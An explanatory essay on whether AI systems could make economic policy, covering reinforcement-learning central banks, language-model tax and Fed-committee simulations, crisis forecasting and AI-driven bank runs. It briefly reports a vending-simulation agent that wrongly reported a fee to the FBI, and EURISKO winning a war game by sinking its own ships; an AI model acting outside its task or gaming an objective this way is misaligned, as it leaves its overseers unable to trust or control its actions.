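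Monti still needed a majority in parliament for every law. Experts could make unpopular decisions because the parties let them take the blame. Monti resigned after Berlusconi's party withdrew its support in December 2012. In the following election his alliance won about 10% of the vote, while the Five Star Movement, a new party hostile to the whole political class, won about a quarter.

Comparing many governments that appointed unelected experts does not settle how well experts manage an economy. Despina Alexiadou and Hakan Gunaydin found in 2019 that European countries were more likely to appoint such experts as finance ministers during severe economic crises. Experts may therefore have poor results because they inherited a crisis, or good results because the economy had little further to fall.

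### How to measure human frailty

An early version of the 150-year study, also titled *Evaluating Policy Institutions* (Barnichon and Mesters, 2023), describes the ideal test. Different policymakers would be given the same goals, manage the same economy and face the same shocks. Any difference in results would then come from their decisions.

To isolate the effect of human weakness, researchers would also have to hold knowledge constant. In an invented example, unemployment reached 25% under the real officials of 1931. It would have reached 23% under calm officials with the same data and beliefs, 12% if those officials also had today's theories, and 8% if they could also see the future. Human weakness would then explain only 2 of the 17 points between the first and last figures, and the older theories would explain 11. Existing studies mostly compare what happened with the best possible response,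 so they cannot separate these causes.

How calm officials would act in a crisis is the hardest thing to observe, but researchers could try to simulate it. The Federal Reserve publishes transcripts and briefing papers from its meetings after about five years. Researchers could disguise the names and dates and give the papers to two groups of experienced officials, one well rested and deciding in private, the other short of sleep and facing a hostile public hearing. If both groups made the same choices, that would suggest that fatigue and public pressure matter little. However, the stakes would be lower than in a real crisis, and some participants would recognise September 2008 despite the disguise.

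Real governments could provide further evidence, as Mississippi did for theory. Term limits bar some American governors from seeking re-election, while others must soon seek it. Comparing how the two groups respond to the same recession, and how their states fare afterwards, would show whether freedom from elections improves decisions. The comparison would be limited, however, because governors cannot print money or set interest rates, and many who cannot seek re-election hope for another office.

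## How AI systems perform as economic policymakers

No country has let an AI run its economy, so researchers have tested AI systems in simulations, putting them in charge of interest rates, taxes and small businesses. A simulation can be rerun with different policymakers, which is impossible with a real crisis such as that of 1931. How well the results apply to a real economy depends on how closely the simulation resembles one.

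### Learning to set interest rates

To train an AI central bank by reinforcement learning, researchers write equations for how inflation and output respond to interest rates, and fit them to past data. The AI starts by choosing interest rates more or less at random. After each simulated quarter it receives a score, which gets worse as inflation and output move further from their targets. Over many thousands of quarters it shifts towards the choices that led to better scores.

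In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) used American data from 1987 to mid-2007 to model the economy. They built one version of the model from a neural network, a program that learns complicated relationships from examples. In that version, their most flexible rules cut the central bank's loss by over 43%. The learned rules also did better in simulation than the interest rates the Fed had set. But the data cover two unusually calm decades and end just before the financial crisis.

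*Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025) tests an AI central bank in a simulated economy. People in this economy mostly expect 2% inflation, the central bank's target, but once inflation rises above the target they begin to expect it to stay high. The AI had to keep inflation at 2% and output at its normal level without moving the interest rate too much, and it knew none of the economy's equations. Its loss, a measure of how far it fell short of these goals, was 11% lower than under the Taylor rule and 6% lower than under the best version of that rule that Flak could find.

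Most of this gain came from moving interest rates more smoothly, which Taylor's formula does not try to do. On inflation and output alone, the AI was better by only about 0.5%. It usually kept output a little below normal, perhaps to guard against outbreaks of inflation. Voters might not accept fewer jobs in exchange for that protection, but the trade was worthwhile under the weights that Flak gave to the three goals.

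The AI's advantage also depended on how people form expectations. In a version where expectations always responded in proportion to inflation, the AI only matched Taylor's formula, and a well-tuned formula would have easily beaten it. In another version, where people lost faith in the target after large misses, the AI's loss was about half the formula's. The version behind the 11% figure fits the data on expectations only about 1% better than the proportional one, so it is hard to tell from past data which kind of economy the AI would govern.

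Flak's AI also had exact figures for the output gap, which real central banks have to estimate and got badly wrong in the 1970s. When Flak hid the output gap, the AI's loss rose by about two-thirds. But the AI did not need an estimate of the *natural interest rate*, the rate that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy. Taylor's formula needs that estimate, and when Flak added realistic errors to it, the AI's loss was 24% lower than the formula's. In a rough trial in the Fed's large model of the American economy, the AI's loss was 5% lower than a Taylor rule's.

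For a course at Stanford University, Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, compared nine learning methods with the Taylor rule. They fitted their model to data from 1955 to 2025. Each quarter, for up to twenty years, the standard learners could raise the interest rate by half a point, lower it by half a point or leave it alone. Scores closer to zero are better:

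| Policymaker | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 |
| Never changing the interest rate | −715 | 409 |
| SARSA, the weakest learner listed | −786 | 447 |

Plain Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, did best. It keeps a table of running estimates of how well each choice works in each of 1,512 possible situations. A deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, barely beat the Taylor rule. The other four learners with published scores did worse than the rule.

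The winning method's 68-point lead over the Taylor rule could be due to chance, because scores varied widely across the 100 to 200 runs on which Wang and colleagues tested each method. Leaving the interest rate unchanged scored only about 5% worse than following the Taylor rule, so the test does not separate good policy from bad very well. Wang and colleagues conclude that such methods could support human decisions but are not ready to guide monetary policy.

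### When people react to the rule

All these AIs practised on equations that stayed the same whatever policy the AIs chose. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such equations are a poor guide to new policies, an argument now known as the *Lucas critique*. People base their decisions on the policy they expect, so a relationship that held under one policy may not hold under another.

In the inflation model from the section on commitment, for example, output equals inflation minus expected inflation. Suppose a central bank has kept inflation at zero on average for decades, with small accidental ups and downs, so that everyone expects zero. Output in the data then rises by one point whenever inflation does, and a researcher who fits an equation to the data will conclude that output equals inflation. An AI trained on this equation would raise inflation to 0.67, which in the simulation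 would reduce the loss by a third, from 2 to 1.33.

If the AI then took over the real economy, people would notice that inflation was now 0.67 and come to expect it. Output would return to normal and the loss would be about 2.44, worse than before the AI took over. Retraining the AI on the new data would repeat the cycle until inflation and the loss reached the same levels as under discretion.

Hinterlang and Tänzer state that their evaluation assumes unchanged equations, so the 43% figure depends on people behaving as they did before 2007. Flak also sets the Lucas critique aside for now, but its simulation includes a partial defence because people start to expect high inflation once they have seen it. An AI that tried to raise output through higher inflation would therefore soon have trouble bringing inflation back down. However, these people look only at past inflation, so they can't respond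 to a new rule until they have seen its results.

The simulated gains could still be real despite the Lucas critique. If a learned rule stays close to what the central bank did before, people have little reason to change their behaviour. When Flak gave the AI the figures available at the time for each quarter from 1965 to 2020, its recommendations followed the Fed's decisions fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.87. A rule with a very large simulated gain probably departs further from past policy, which makes the simulation less reliable.

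One remedy is to let the simulated people learn too. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England working paper, uses reinforcement learning to represent people who are not perfectly rational. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), in an earlier version of this work a household learned how much to work, spend and save while the central bank followed a fixed rule. The household settled into a stable pattern under more kinds of policy than older theories of learning allow. An experiment could answer Lucas's critique only if the household and the central bank learned at the same time and the household reacted much as real people do.

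### Taxing simulated workers

Language models can simulate people who respond to policy. In *LLM Economist* (2025), a language model sets tax brackets for a hundred simulated workers. Each worker is also a language model, given a short biography, and decides how much to work under the new taxes. The workers periodically vote on who should set the taxes. According to the paper, this reduces the problem Lucas identified because the rules change along with the economy.

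*TaxAgent* (2025) compared an AI tax planner with three other tax systems, including a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates tax rates from how much less people work when taxes rise. The AI's taxes had the best overall result in the simulation, with more equality and little loss of output.

Simulated workers can change their behaviour in ways that fixed equations don't allow, but they may not change it as real workers would. A language model playing an entrepreneur who dislikes redistribution might act out a stereotype. If it exaggerated how much less such a person would work if taxes rose, the planner would tax entrepreneurs too lightly.

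*SimCity* (2025) uses language models to simulate households, firms, a central bank and a government, and it reproduces several familiar economic patterns. However, the paper warns that the simulation has not been fitted to real data and does not predict reality. *GPS-Bench* (2026) argues more broadly that simulated officials and citizens can behave plausibly without doing what real ones do, and that researchers rarely check such simulations against actual events. So far, the tax studies show only that an AI can design good taxes for workers who are themselves AIs.

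### A simulated central bank committee

Researchers have checked FOMC In Silico, a simulation of the Federal Open Market Committee, against 26 years of real decisions by the twelve people who set American interest rates. Each simulated member is a language model given a real official's biography and recent speeches, and the economic figures available at the time. The members discuss the economy and say which rate they favour. The chair then proposes a rate, and they vote.

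*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2025) used AI to simulate the July 2025 meeting of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee. The simulated committee agreed unanimously on a rate of 4.42%, within the existing range of 4.25% to 4.50%. Under simulated political pressure for lower rates, the average fell only slightly, to about 4.38%, but members dissented in 88% of the runs.

The researchers had built part of that result into the experiment by lowering the interest rate the chair proposed and making votes for high rates more harmful to members' careers than votes for low ones. The dissenter was almost always the simulated Christopher Waller, whom they had given a 90% chance of becoming the next chair.

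Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in a later version of *FOMC In Silico*, covered 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026. The errors below are in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point:

| Method | Average error | Direction right | Average error when the Fed changed the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 91% | 12.8 |
| The same members' opinions without debate | 7.5 | 93% | 13.6 |
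| Predicting no change | 12.6 | 66% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28% | 35.0 |

Debate made the simulated members agree more often but did not make the predictions more accurate. Kazinnik and Sinclair also made the task much easier by resetting the simulation to the actual interest rate and giving it the committee's last statement before each meeting. It had to predict only the next step, so its errors could not build up. Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank, notes in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, a set of slides about an earlier version of the study, that accuracy was "much lower" in a test without these inputs.

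The language model might also have memorized the decisions, since it could state 97% of them correctly when asked. But its average error was 9.1 basis points for meetings after its training data ended, close to the 8.2 for earlier ones. This suggests it wasn't relying only on memory, although only 22 meetings came after the cutoff. In predictions that Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded before two meetings in 2026, the simulation forecast a small cut in April and a small rise in June, but the Fed left the rate unchanged both times. A corrected version gets both right, but the correction was made after the decisions were known.

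### Matching officials and resisting them

This test scores the simulated committee on how closely it matches the Fed's decisions, so a perfect score would require repeating the Fed's mistakes. In 2020 and 2021 the committee matched the direction of the Fed's decision at every meeting, which meant keeping interest rates near zero while inflation rose sharply, a policy Orphanides calls an error. In January 2022 it chose to start raising rates, one meeting before the Fed did. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, it chose to cut the rate by one percentage point, while the Fed cut it by half a point. Both choices count among the simulation's largest errors, though they might have been better than the Fed's.

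The 2026 version also includes a better test of political pressure, in which a president demands an interest rate one percentage point lower. When only the chair knows about the demand and proposes the president's rate, the other members vote it down and the outcome hardly changes. When the president makes the demand in public, the committee's rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points, even though the announcement contains no economic information. A public demand for higher rates raises it by a similar amount.

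This doesn't show that an AI ruler would give in to politicians, because the models were playing human officials and had learned from much writing about how such people behave. An AI instructed to ignore politicians might give in more or less than these simulated officials did. It would also have no colleagues to outvote it if somebody tampered with it, unless its designers used several independent systems.

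In another experiment, more relevant to AI rule, Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated three committees with the same language model and the same economic data, which showed rising unemployment and stubborn inflation. They changed only four of the twelve biographies. By the end of the year, the committee with more members who worried about inflation had set an interest rate of 4.06%, while the one with more members who worried about unemployment had set 2.38%.

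Changing the committee's legal goal had much less effect. During the inflation of 2021 and 2022, an instruction to target inflation alone raised the interest rate by about 6 basis points per meeting, partly because the committee moves gradually. If an AI ruler behaved similarly, a parliament that controlled its official goal might have less influence than whoever wrote the description of its character.

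### Keeping to a plan

A ruler has to stay on course for years, and early AI agents struggled to stay on course even when running a vending machine. In Vending-Bench, a test from 2025, an agent had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily $2 fee over about two thousand messages. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) says the test exposed failures of long-term coherence. Some agents forgot their orders or misread delivery dates and never recovered. One wrongly believed it had closed the business and reported the continuing fee to the FBI as a crime.

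Newer agents can work for much longer. According to *Business Arena* (2026), the best models can stay coherent through long tasks such as repairing large programs, but those tasks have a correct answer and nothing else changes while the agent works. Business simulations are closer to government in these respects. The successor to Vending-Bench lasts a simulated year and adds suppliers who work against the agent.

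In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five agents each ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Four did worse than a simple program that managed stock by fixed rules. Like the Taylor rule, the program was hard to beat, and fixed rules have the advantage of working the same way throughout.

Running vending machines is much easier than governing, because the agent has one aim and can measure its success by its bank balance. There seems to be no comparable test of an AI governing a realistic economy for several years, so we don't know how steadily an AI would govern over a term of office.

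### Wording and pressure

An AI might keep to a plan and still change its answer when somebody rephrases a question, as language models did with the moral dilemmas of Cheung and colleagues. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a choice between their own interest and the group's, in which the result depended on how many others chose the same option. Depositors in a bank run face a similar choice. Each model answered two logically equivalent versions of the question 20 times. The models chose one option 4.3% of the time in the first version and 68.8% in the second.

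Political language also affects models' answers. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), wording associated with one political side moved answers towards that side, and sometimes reversed them. All seven models changed their answers when a question contained a politically slanted assumption. A government that asked its AI about a "death tax" might therefore get different advice from one that asked about an "inheritance tax".

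A model's resistance to pressure is hard to measure because the result depends on how researchers apply the pressure. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested twelve forms of pressure on three small models answering factual questions. One model gave way at rates ranging from 22 percentage points below the rate for a standard script to 8 points above it. Larger models might do better, and a policy choice is different from a factual question. In the simulated Fed, three versions of the president's public campaign had similar effects, between 9.9 and 12.5 basis points.

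Rewording a question doesn't affect an AI like Flak's, just as it didn't affect Goldberg's formulas. But such an AI takes only a few numbers as input, so it can't use a news report that a large bank is about to fail. A language model can use the report, though a misleading one could also influence its decisions.

### What would count as evidence

The ideal test that Barnichon and Mesters describe for human policymakers could also show whether an AI governs better than people. The AI would manage one copy of an economy and a team of experienced officials would manage another, while policy in a third copy would follow a simple rule. All three would use the same imperfect figures. Officials with an AI adviser could manage a fourth copy, since an AI might improve government without ruling.

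In a test of AI policymaking, real people would have to make the economic decisions that the policies affect. Economists already run small laboratory economies in which volunteers earn money by working, trading and predicting prices. Volunteers who knew the AI's rule could try to exploit it, unlike simulated people whose behavior follows fixed equations. People who had no part in designing the AI should choose the economic shocks, and others should try to mislead and pressure both the AI and the human officials.

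Past decisions could provide a limited test of how well an AI makes economic policy. *GPS-Bench* uses public records to reconstruct what was known before a government acted, then tests whether an AI can predict the policy that followed. Researchers could ask an AI what it would have done instead, but they could not observe how its policy would have turned out.

A government would still want evidence from the real world, where only a very large improvement would be clear within a human lifetime. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the best learner led the Taylor rule by 68 points, while scores typically varied by about 400 points between runs. For an 80% chance of confirming a lead that size by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 600 separate twenty-year runs of each, or 12,000 years under each policymaker.

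Testing an AI on smaller decisions would provide evidence much sooner. A government could choose 400 towns, let an AI allocate money for job training in a random half of them, and leave officials in charge in the rest. After five years, independent auditors could compare how many trainees had found lasting work. This would be good evidence about job training, but weak evidence about how the AI would handle a banking crisis, because there might not be one during the trial.

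## Whether an AI could foresee and manage a rare crisis

An AI might see a financial crisis coming early enough for the government to prevent it, or it might choose better measures once the crisis had begun. These are separate abilities, since a government with a year's warning still has to decide which banks to save, and it may decide well even in a crisis that nobody predicted.

### How often people see a recession coming

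Human forecasters rarely predict recessions early, so an AI would have a low standard to beat. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. It defines a recession as a calendar year in which a country's output fell, which happened 153 times, or in about 12% of cases. In April of the year before, the average private forecast predicted only 5 of the 153, along with 8 recessions that never came. By October of the recession year, forecasters had recognised 118 and raised 33 false alarms. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did about as badly, with 6 correct predictions and 14 false ones in April of the year before.

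According to VoxEU, private forecasters predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 late in the preceding year. In September 2009, when the severity of the crisis was clear, they predicted recessions in eight countries for 2010 and were right about three. BNN Bloomberg (2019) quotes the economist Andrew Brigden saying that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead. He credited the IMF with correctly predicting recessions in Equatorial Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Nauru.

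Whether a machine could do better depends on why people fail. They may lack the information. They may fear for their reputations, since a forecaster who wrongly predicts a recession stands out, while one who misses it makes the same mistake as many others. Or they may revise their views too slowly, as Nordhaus argued in 1987. A machine could avoid the fear and the slow revision, but not the lack of information.

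An and colleagues found that forecasters also underestimate booms, even in December of the boom year. A fear of wrongly predicting recessions would not explain that, so the researchers think a lack of information is the more likely cause. They did find that forecasters revise slowly. When forecasters had changed a forecast by one point between October and April, they typically changed it by another third of a point in the same direction by the next October. A program could learn this pattern and make the whole change at once. But the pattern did not show up clearly in recession years, so the correction would help least in recessions, when a government would most need it.

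### Learning from 140 years of crises

Financial crises, in which banks suffer runs and heavy losses and often need rescuing, are rarer than recessions. Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, used records from 17 rich countries between 1870 and 2016, which contain 90 crises in 2,499 country-years (one country in one year). They left out the world wars, the later years of the Depression, the years just after each crisis and any year with missing figures. That left 1,249 country-years, of which 95 fell one or two years before a crisis. They then tried to identify those 95 with several machine-learning programs, using twelve figures such as the growth of credit, share prices and public debt.

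The best program used hundreds of decision trees. Each tree sorted country-years with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether credit grew by more than 1%, and the program averaged their answers. When the researchers set it to catch 80% of the pre-crisis years, it raised false alarms in 18% of the other years. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method, raised them in 31%. With a target of 70%, the false alarm rates were 10% for the program and 16% for logistic regression.

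The most useful warning signs were fast credit growth and short-term interest rates close to or above long-term ones. Credit growth below about 3% a year was usually harmless, but the risk of a crisis rose sharply when growth was well above that. The tree models learned this threshold from the data, whereas a researcher using ordinary regression would have had to specify it in advance.

These tests were easier than real forecasting. The researchers trained each program on a random four-fifths of the country-years and tested it on the rest, so a program could learn from the crisis of 2008 before being tested on the one of 1929. Bluwstein and colleagues say their main results generally held when the programs could use only earlier data.

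Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2019), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found that ordinary regression would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis in many countries, and that machine learning did not improve on it. *Does Machine Learning Help us Predict Banking Crises?*, another version of the study, covers about 45 years of data from advanced economies. The machine-learning programs fitted the past very closely but predicted worse than regression when forecasting from earlier data alone. This held for different definitions of a crisis and sets of indicators.

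The two teams used different periods and data, which may explain the disagreement. Both found that credit booms often come before crises. A finance ministry can watch credit growth without AI, so the case for a more advanced system depends on whether it would predict crises better, which researchers still dispute.

### Why most warnings would be false

Even a good prediction program's warnings would usually be wrong. Suppose crises occur in 4% of country-years, and a program catches 80% of them and raises false alarms in 10% of the other years. In 1,000 country-years there are 40 crises, and the program catches 32. It also gives 96 false alarms in the 960 years without a crisis, so only a quarter of its 128 warnings are right.

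The table compares this program with the two methods that Bluwstein and colleagues tested, using their false alarm rates and the same 4% frequency:

| Method | Crises caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program in the example | 32 | 96 | 25% |
| Decision trees | 32 | 173 | 16% |
| Ordinary regression | 32 | 298 | 10% |

In the study's own sample, about 27% of the trees' warnings would be right, because a warning in either of the two years before a crisis counted as correct.

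A warning that is right one time in four can still be valuable because it raises the estimated risk of a crisis from 4% to 25%. Such a warning justifies any precaution that costs less than a quarter of the damage it would prevent in a real crisis. If making banks hold more capital would prevent 40 billion of damage, it is worth doing after a warning as long as it costs less than 10 billion, but closing a large bank on the same evidence would be reckless.

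Acting on warnings also makes them harder to judge. If the government makes banks safer and no crisis follows, nobody can tell whether the warning was false or the precaution worked. Voters did not reward presidents for preparing for floods, and they may similarly conclude that the AI wasted their money.

### What forecasting tournaments test

Language models can read the news and reason about it, so they don't depend on a table of past crises. Forecasting tournaments test this reasoning by asking people and AI systems for the probability of events that have not happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called ForecastBench, which scores each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

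In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). It expected the models to catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth among several hundred entrants.

Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and are about subjects such as elections, wars and company news. Software generates the others from regularly updated data, such as whether a share price or an interest rate will have risen by a certain date. Organisers need questions that will soon have clear answers, so these contests test short-term judgement on many ordinary events, and a system could win one without being tested on a banking crisis.

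A good score in a tournament doesn't show that a forecaster can foresee crises either. If crises occur in 4% of country-years, someone who knew nothing about any particular country could answer 4% for every country every year and score about 0.038, which is much better than the superforecasters' score.

### Danielsson and Uthemann's argument

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) want central banks to lend automatically in a run, but they are much more doubtful about letting an AI manage a whole crisis. They expect AI to outperform people at routine supervision, such as spotting fraud, because supervisors have plenty of examples, the rules rarely change and mistakes do little damage. In a systemic crisis, there are fewer examples to learn from, the rules are more likely to change and mistakes do more damage.

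The typical rich country has a crisis only about once in 43 years. All crises share some causes: banks borrow heavily, everyone rushes for safety at once, and nobody knows who is in trouble. But each crisis is unique in its details. In 2008 the main channel was risky mortgages that banks had packaged into complicated bonds, and supervisors learned only afterwards that they should have been watching those. Ordinary market data don't make up for the shortage of examples, because financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the other one.

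Danielsson and Uthemann go further, saying that crises must surprise the authorities, who would otherwise have prevented them. But an authority may see a danger and fail to act because the remedy is unpopular, and Beutel and colleagues' regression would have warned many countries before 2008. A government can also know that its banks are vulnerable without knowing what will set off a panic.

The goal can also change in the middle of a crisis. The authorities enter a crisis with a rulebook, but may then find that the law forbids the best remedy. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor has found that politicians and courts tend to accept suspending the law in such cases. Politicians take charge because only they have the legitimacy to change the law or move large sums from one group to another. They negotiate with central bankers, regulators and bank managers, who reveal information they had kept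 confidential. Together they sometimes invent a new solution, as Sweden did in 1992 when it separated its banks' good loans from their bad ones.

Danielsson and Uthemann mention Credit Suisse, which nearly collapsed in March 2023. The Swiss government used emergency powers to let UBS, a rival bank, buy it without a shareholder vote. The regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds, although shareholders, who normally lose everything first, received about 3 billion. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off was unlawful, and the regulator appealed. An AI told to keep the financial system stable and obey the law would have had to decide which instruction mattered more, or what the law allowed, before a court had ruled.

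Private firms would also have AI, which would adapt to the authority's AI as the Lucas critique predicts, but learn faster than people do. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann, 2022) compares finance with the board game Go. AlphaZero became better at Go than any human within 48 hours by playing against itself, which was possible because the rules never change and both players want to win. In finance, new kinds of firm keep appearing, their aims are partly hidden, and they can change the rules. An AI with fixed, published goals would also be easier to exploit than officials who keep their intentions vague.

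The danger grows if people trust the AI because of its success at easier work. A bank or regulator that sees it handle thousands of routine cases well will give it harder ones, until it has to manage a crisis with hardly any relevant data. Danielsson and Uthemann call this *wrong-way risk*, because the AI is least reliable when its decisions matter most.

### A model of runs

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use game theory to examine what happens when investors have AI. Each investor either runs, withdrawing her money, or stays. Staying costs *c* and pays *b* if there is no crisis, while running costs and pays nothing. A crisis happens if investors withdraw more money than the system can survive losing.

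Let *c* be 4 and *b* be 10. An investor who stays gains 6 if there is no crisis and loses 4 if there is one, so she should stay only if the chance of avoiding a crisis is at least 40%. That chance depends on what the others do. In the model, each investor has slightly different information about how strong the system is, so an investor who is exactly undecided between staying and running treats every possible size of run as equally likely.

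The system is safer when people are slow to withdraw their money. If everyone who runs gets out, a run is equally likely to remove any share of the money, from none to all of it. A system that can survive losing 40% then has a 40% chance of surviving, and any weaker system suffers a crisis. But if only half of those who run get out in time, even a universal run removes only half the money. A system that can survive losing 20% then has the same 40% chance, because 20 is 40% of 50.

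In the model AI always gets out in time. If *s* is the share of investors who use AI and *p* is the chance that a person gets out, a crisis occurs whenever the share of withdrawals that the system can survive is below

(*c* ÷ *b*) × [(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s*]

With *p* at one half, the results are:

| Investors using AI | Most money that can leave | Crisis if the system cannot survive losing |
|---|---|---|
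| None | 50% | 20% |
| Half | 75% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 40% |

A system that can survive losing a quarter of its money is safe when all its investors are human but fails when half of them use AI.

Better information makes runs more complete without moving the threshold. Some investors run and others stay when they have only a rough idea of how strong the system is, but when they know its strength almost exactly, they all stay if it is above the threshold and all run if it is below. A small piece of bad news can then turn a calm market into a full run.

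A further danger is that investors' AI systems may all use the same data and similar methods, so that each can predict what the others will conclude. It can then be a stable outcome either for all investors to keep their money in a bank or for all of them to withdraw it, and a rumour may determine which happens. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to smooth out small disturbances in normal times but make the rare large ones faster and more severe.

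Past events support parts of this. In October 1987 American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day, partly because many funds used programs that sold automatically as prices fell. In March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and many needed only a phone to do so.

The model doesn't estimate how much more likely crises will become, because nobody has measured *p* or the other quantities for AI. Even its prediction that they become more likely comes from assuming that AI always gets its money out in time. This is plausible while only a few investors have AI, but much less plausible when everyone does, since a bank cannot pay all its depositors in the same minute. The model also has no central bank.

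### Replies to the argument

Danielsson and Uthemann mainly have in mind systems that find statistical patterns. A language model has also been trained on histories of crises going back centuries and the theories economists drew from them. People learn about crises in much the same way, and before 2008 Bernanke knew depressions only from research. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that people also struggle with scarce data and unclear goals. When they revised their paper in 2024, they thought AI only matched patterns and could not yet put policy decisions in context. Models have improved a great deal since, so this view needs testing again.

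An AI trained on accounts of past crises may still seem better at managing them than it is. In the early 1980s a program called EURISKO won a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could keep moving. ChatGPT gave Danielsson and Uthemann a sensible answer when they asked whether an admiral may do that, but its training data probably included accounts of EURISKO. A model that explains perfectly what the Fed should have done in 1931 is likewise relying on historians who knew how the crisis turned out.

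Changing goals are less of an obstacle for a language model than for older systems, which needed their goal expressed as a numerical score. Ministers can tell a language model in one sentence that protecting pensioners now matters more than protecting bondholders. This works well as long as ministers are in charge. An AI whose decisions nobody could appeal would have to change its own goals, and nobody would be there to judge whether it had changed them rightly.

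Simulations could partly make up for the lack of real crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest using AI as a laboratory for policy, and they concede that an AI could learn how people react to a policy if its training data included enough past changes of that kind. It could not learn how people would react to measures that nobody has tried. They also propose that the central bank's AI question the banks' systems, which could help with this. The Bank of England has done something similar with human staff, in two slow rounds. But banks might distort their answers, since a bank that hoped for a rescue would have a reason to say that it would sell everything without one.

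Speed could also help the authority. Suppose half the investors in the model use AI, but the central bank's own system lends so quickly and cheaply that the cost of staying falls from 4 to 2. The crisis threshold then drops from 30% to 15%, which is lower than it was without AI or central bank help. Danielsson and Uthemann answer that the authority has the harder task, because it has to watch every weak point while an attacker needs to find only one. That is a good reason to expect some crises to happen anyway, but it applies equally to human authorities, who would have to watch the same weak points more slowly.

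None of this shows that people would manage an AI-driven crisis better. Danielsson and Uthemann describe the human process at its best, with everyone improvising in one room. The euro crisis shows how long that process can take when participants disagree about who should pay. Still, Danielsson and Uthemann's argument gives good reason to doubt any claim that an AI has already learned from data how to manage crises.

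### Knowledge that does not exist yet

The economist Friedrich Hayek would have doubted that any central authority, human or machine, could know enough. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which vessel has empty space this week, and an estate agent knows which owner is about to sell. Prices let others act on such facts without learning them. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and factories use less of it without knowing why.

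Hayek was arguing against central planning, and in the 1960s the socialist economist Oskar Lange replied that a computer could now solve a planner's equations in less than a second. AI has revived the dispute. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue that AI can turn local know-how into data and process far more of it than any head office could before, which may move decisions towards the centre. Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argued in 2023 that computing power does not address the problem, because people produce much of this knowledge only by trading. For example, a shopkeeper finds out what customers will pay by setting a price and seeing who buys.

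The mortgage losses of 2008 were already in firms' accounts, so an AI with the legal power to read them might have added up the losses. Much of the obstacle was legal, since firms keep most of their data to themselves and regulators are often not allowed to share what they have. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest a partial solution called federated learning, in which each bank trains a shared model on its own records and shares only the resulting model settings.

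The price of a mortgage bond on Monday depends on how frightened buyers are by then, which depends partly on what the government announces on Sunday. Buyers haven't yet decided what they will pay, so no database contains that price. An AI could estimate it, as officials do, but both could be badly wrong.

Hayek's argument applies most strongly to an AI that replaced markets, because such an AI would destroy the prices it needed to learn from. An AI that intervened in markets only during a crisis could still learn from prices until the panic began. After that, both the AI and a human minister would have few reliable prices to use.

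### Sealed forecasts and sealed advice

Researchers could test foresight by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcome. Every three months, an AI, a panel of economists and a simple regression would each estimate the probability of a crisis in each of 60 countries and submit the estimates to an independent body. The body would keep the forecasts sealed for a few years so that a warning could not start a run. It would then publish all of them, so developers could not leave out the bad ones.

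At a rate of 4%, this would cover about 24 crises in ten years. Because crises arrive in clusters, as in 2008, they would provide less evidence than 24 separate events. The differences in score would also be small. On the tournament scale, the program that is right about one warning in four would score about 0.032 if it stated its probabilities correctly, against 0.038 for someone who always answered 4%. A decade might not be enough to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. The body would also have to decide whether to give the government a sealed warning that looked convincing, since withholding it could do a country great harm and passing it on would spoil the test.

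Crisis management is harder to score than foresight. Danielsson and Uthemann propose tabletop exercises in which an AI advises on invented crises. To test the points they raise, the organisers could change the law or the government's goal halfway through, and rival teams could run AI systems for the private banks. Human officials would do the same exercise, and judges would read the advice without knowing whether it came from an official or the AI.

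Small bank failures would add real cases for testing an AI. In the United States, 465 banks failed between 2008 and 2012, and an AI could have estimated the losses and recommended a buyer for each. Danielsson and Uthemann regard handling such failures as a clear task with moderate consequences. But few of these failures set off a panic, so they would test an AI's skill at valuation more than its ability to manage a crisis.

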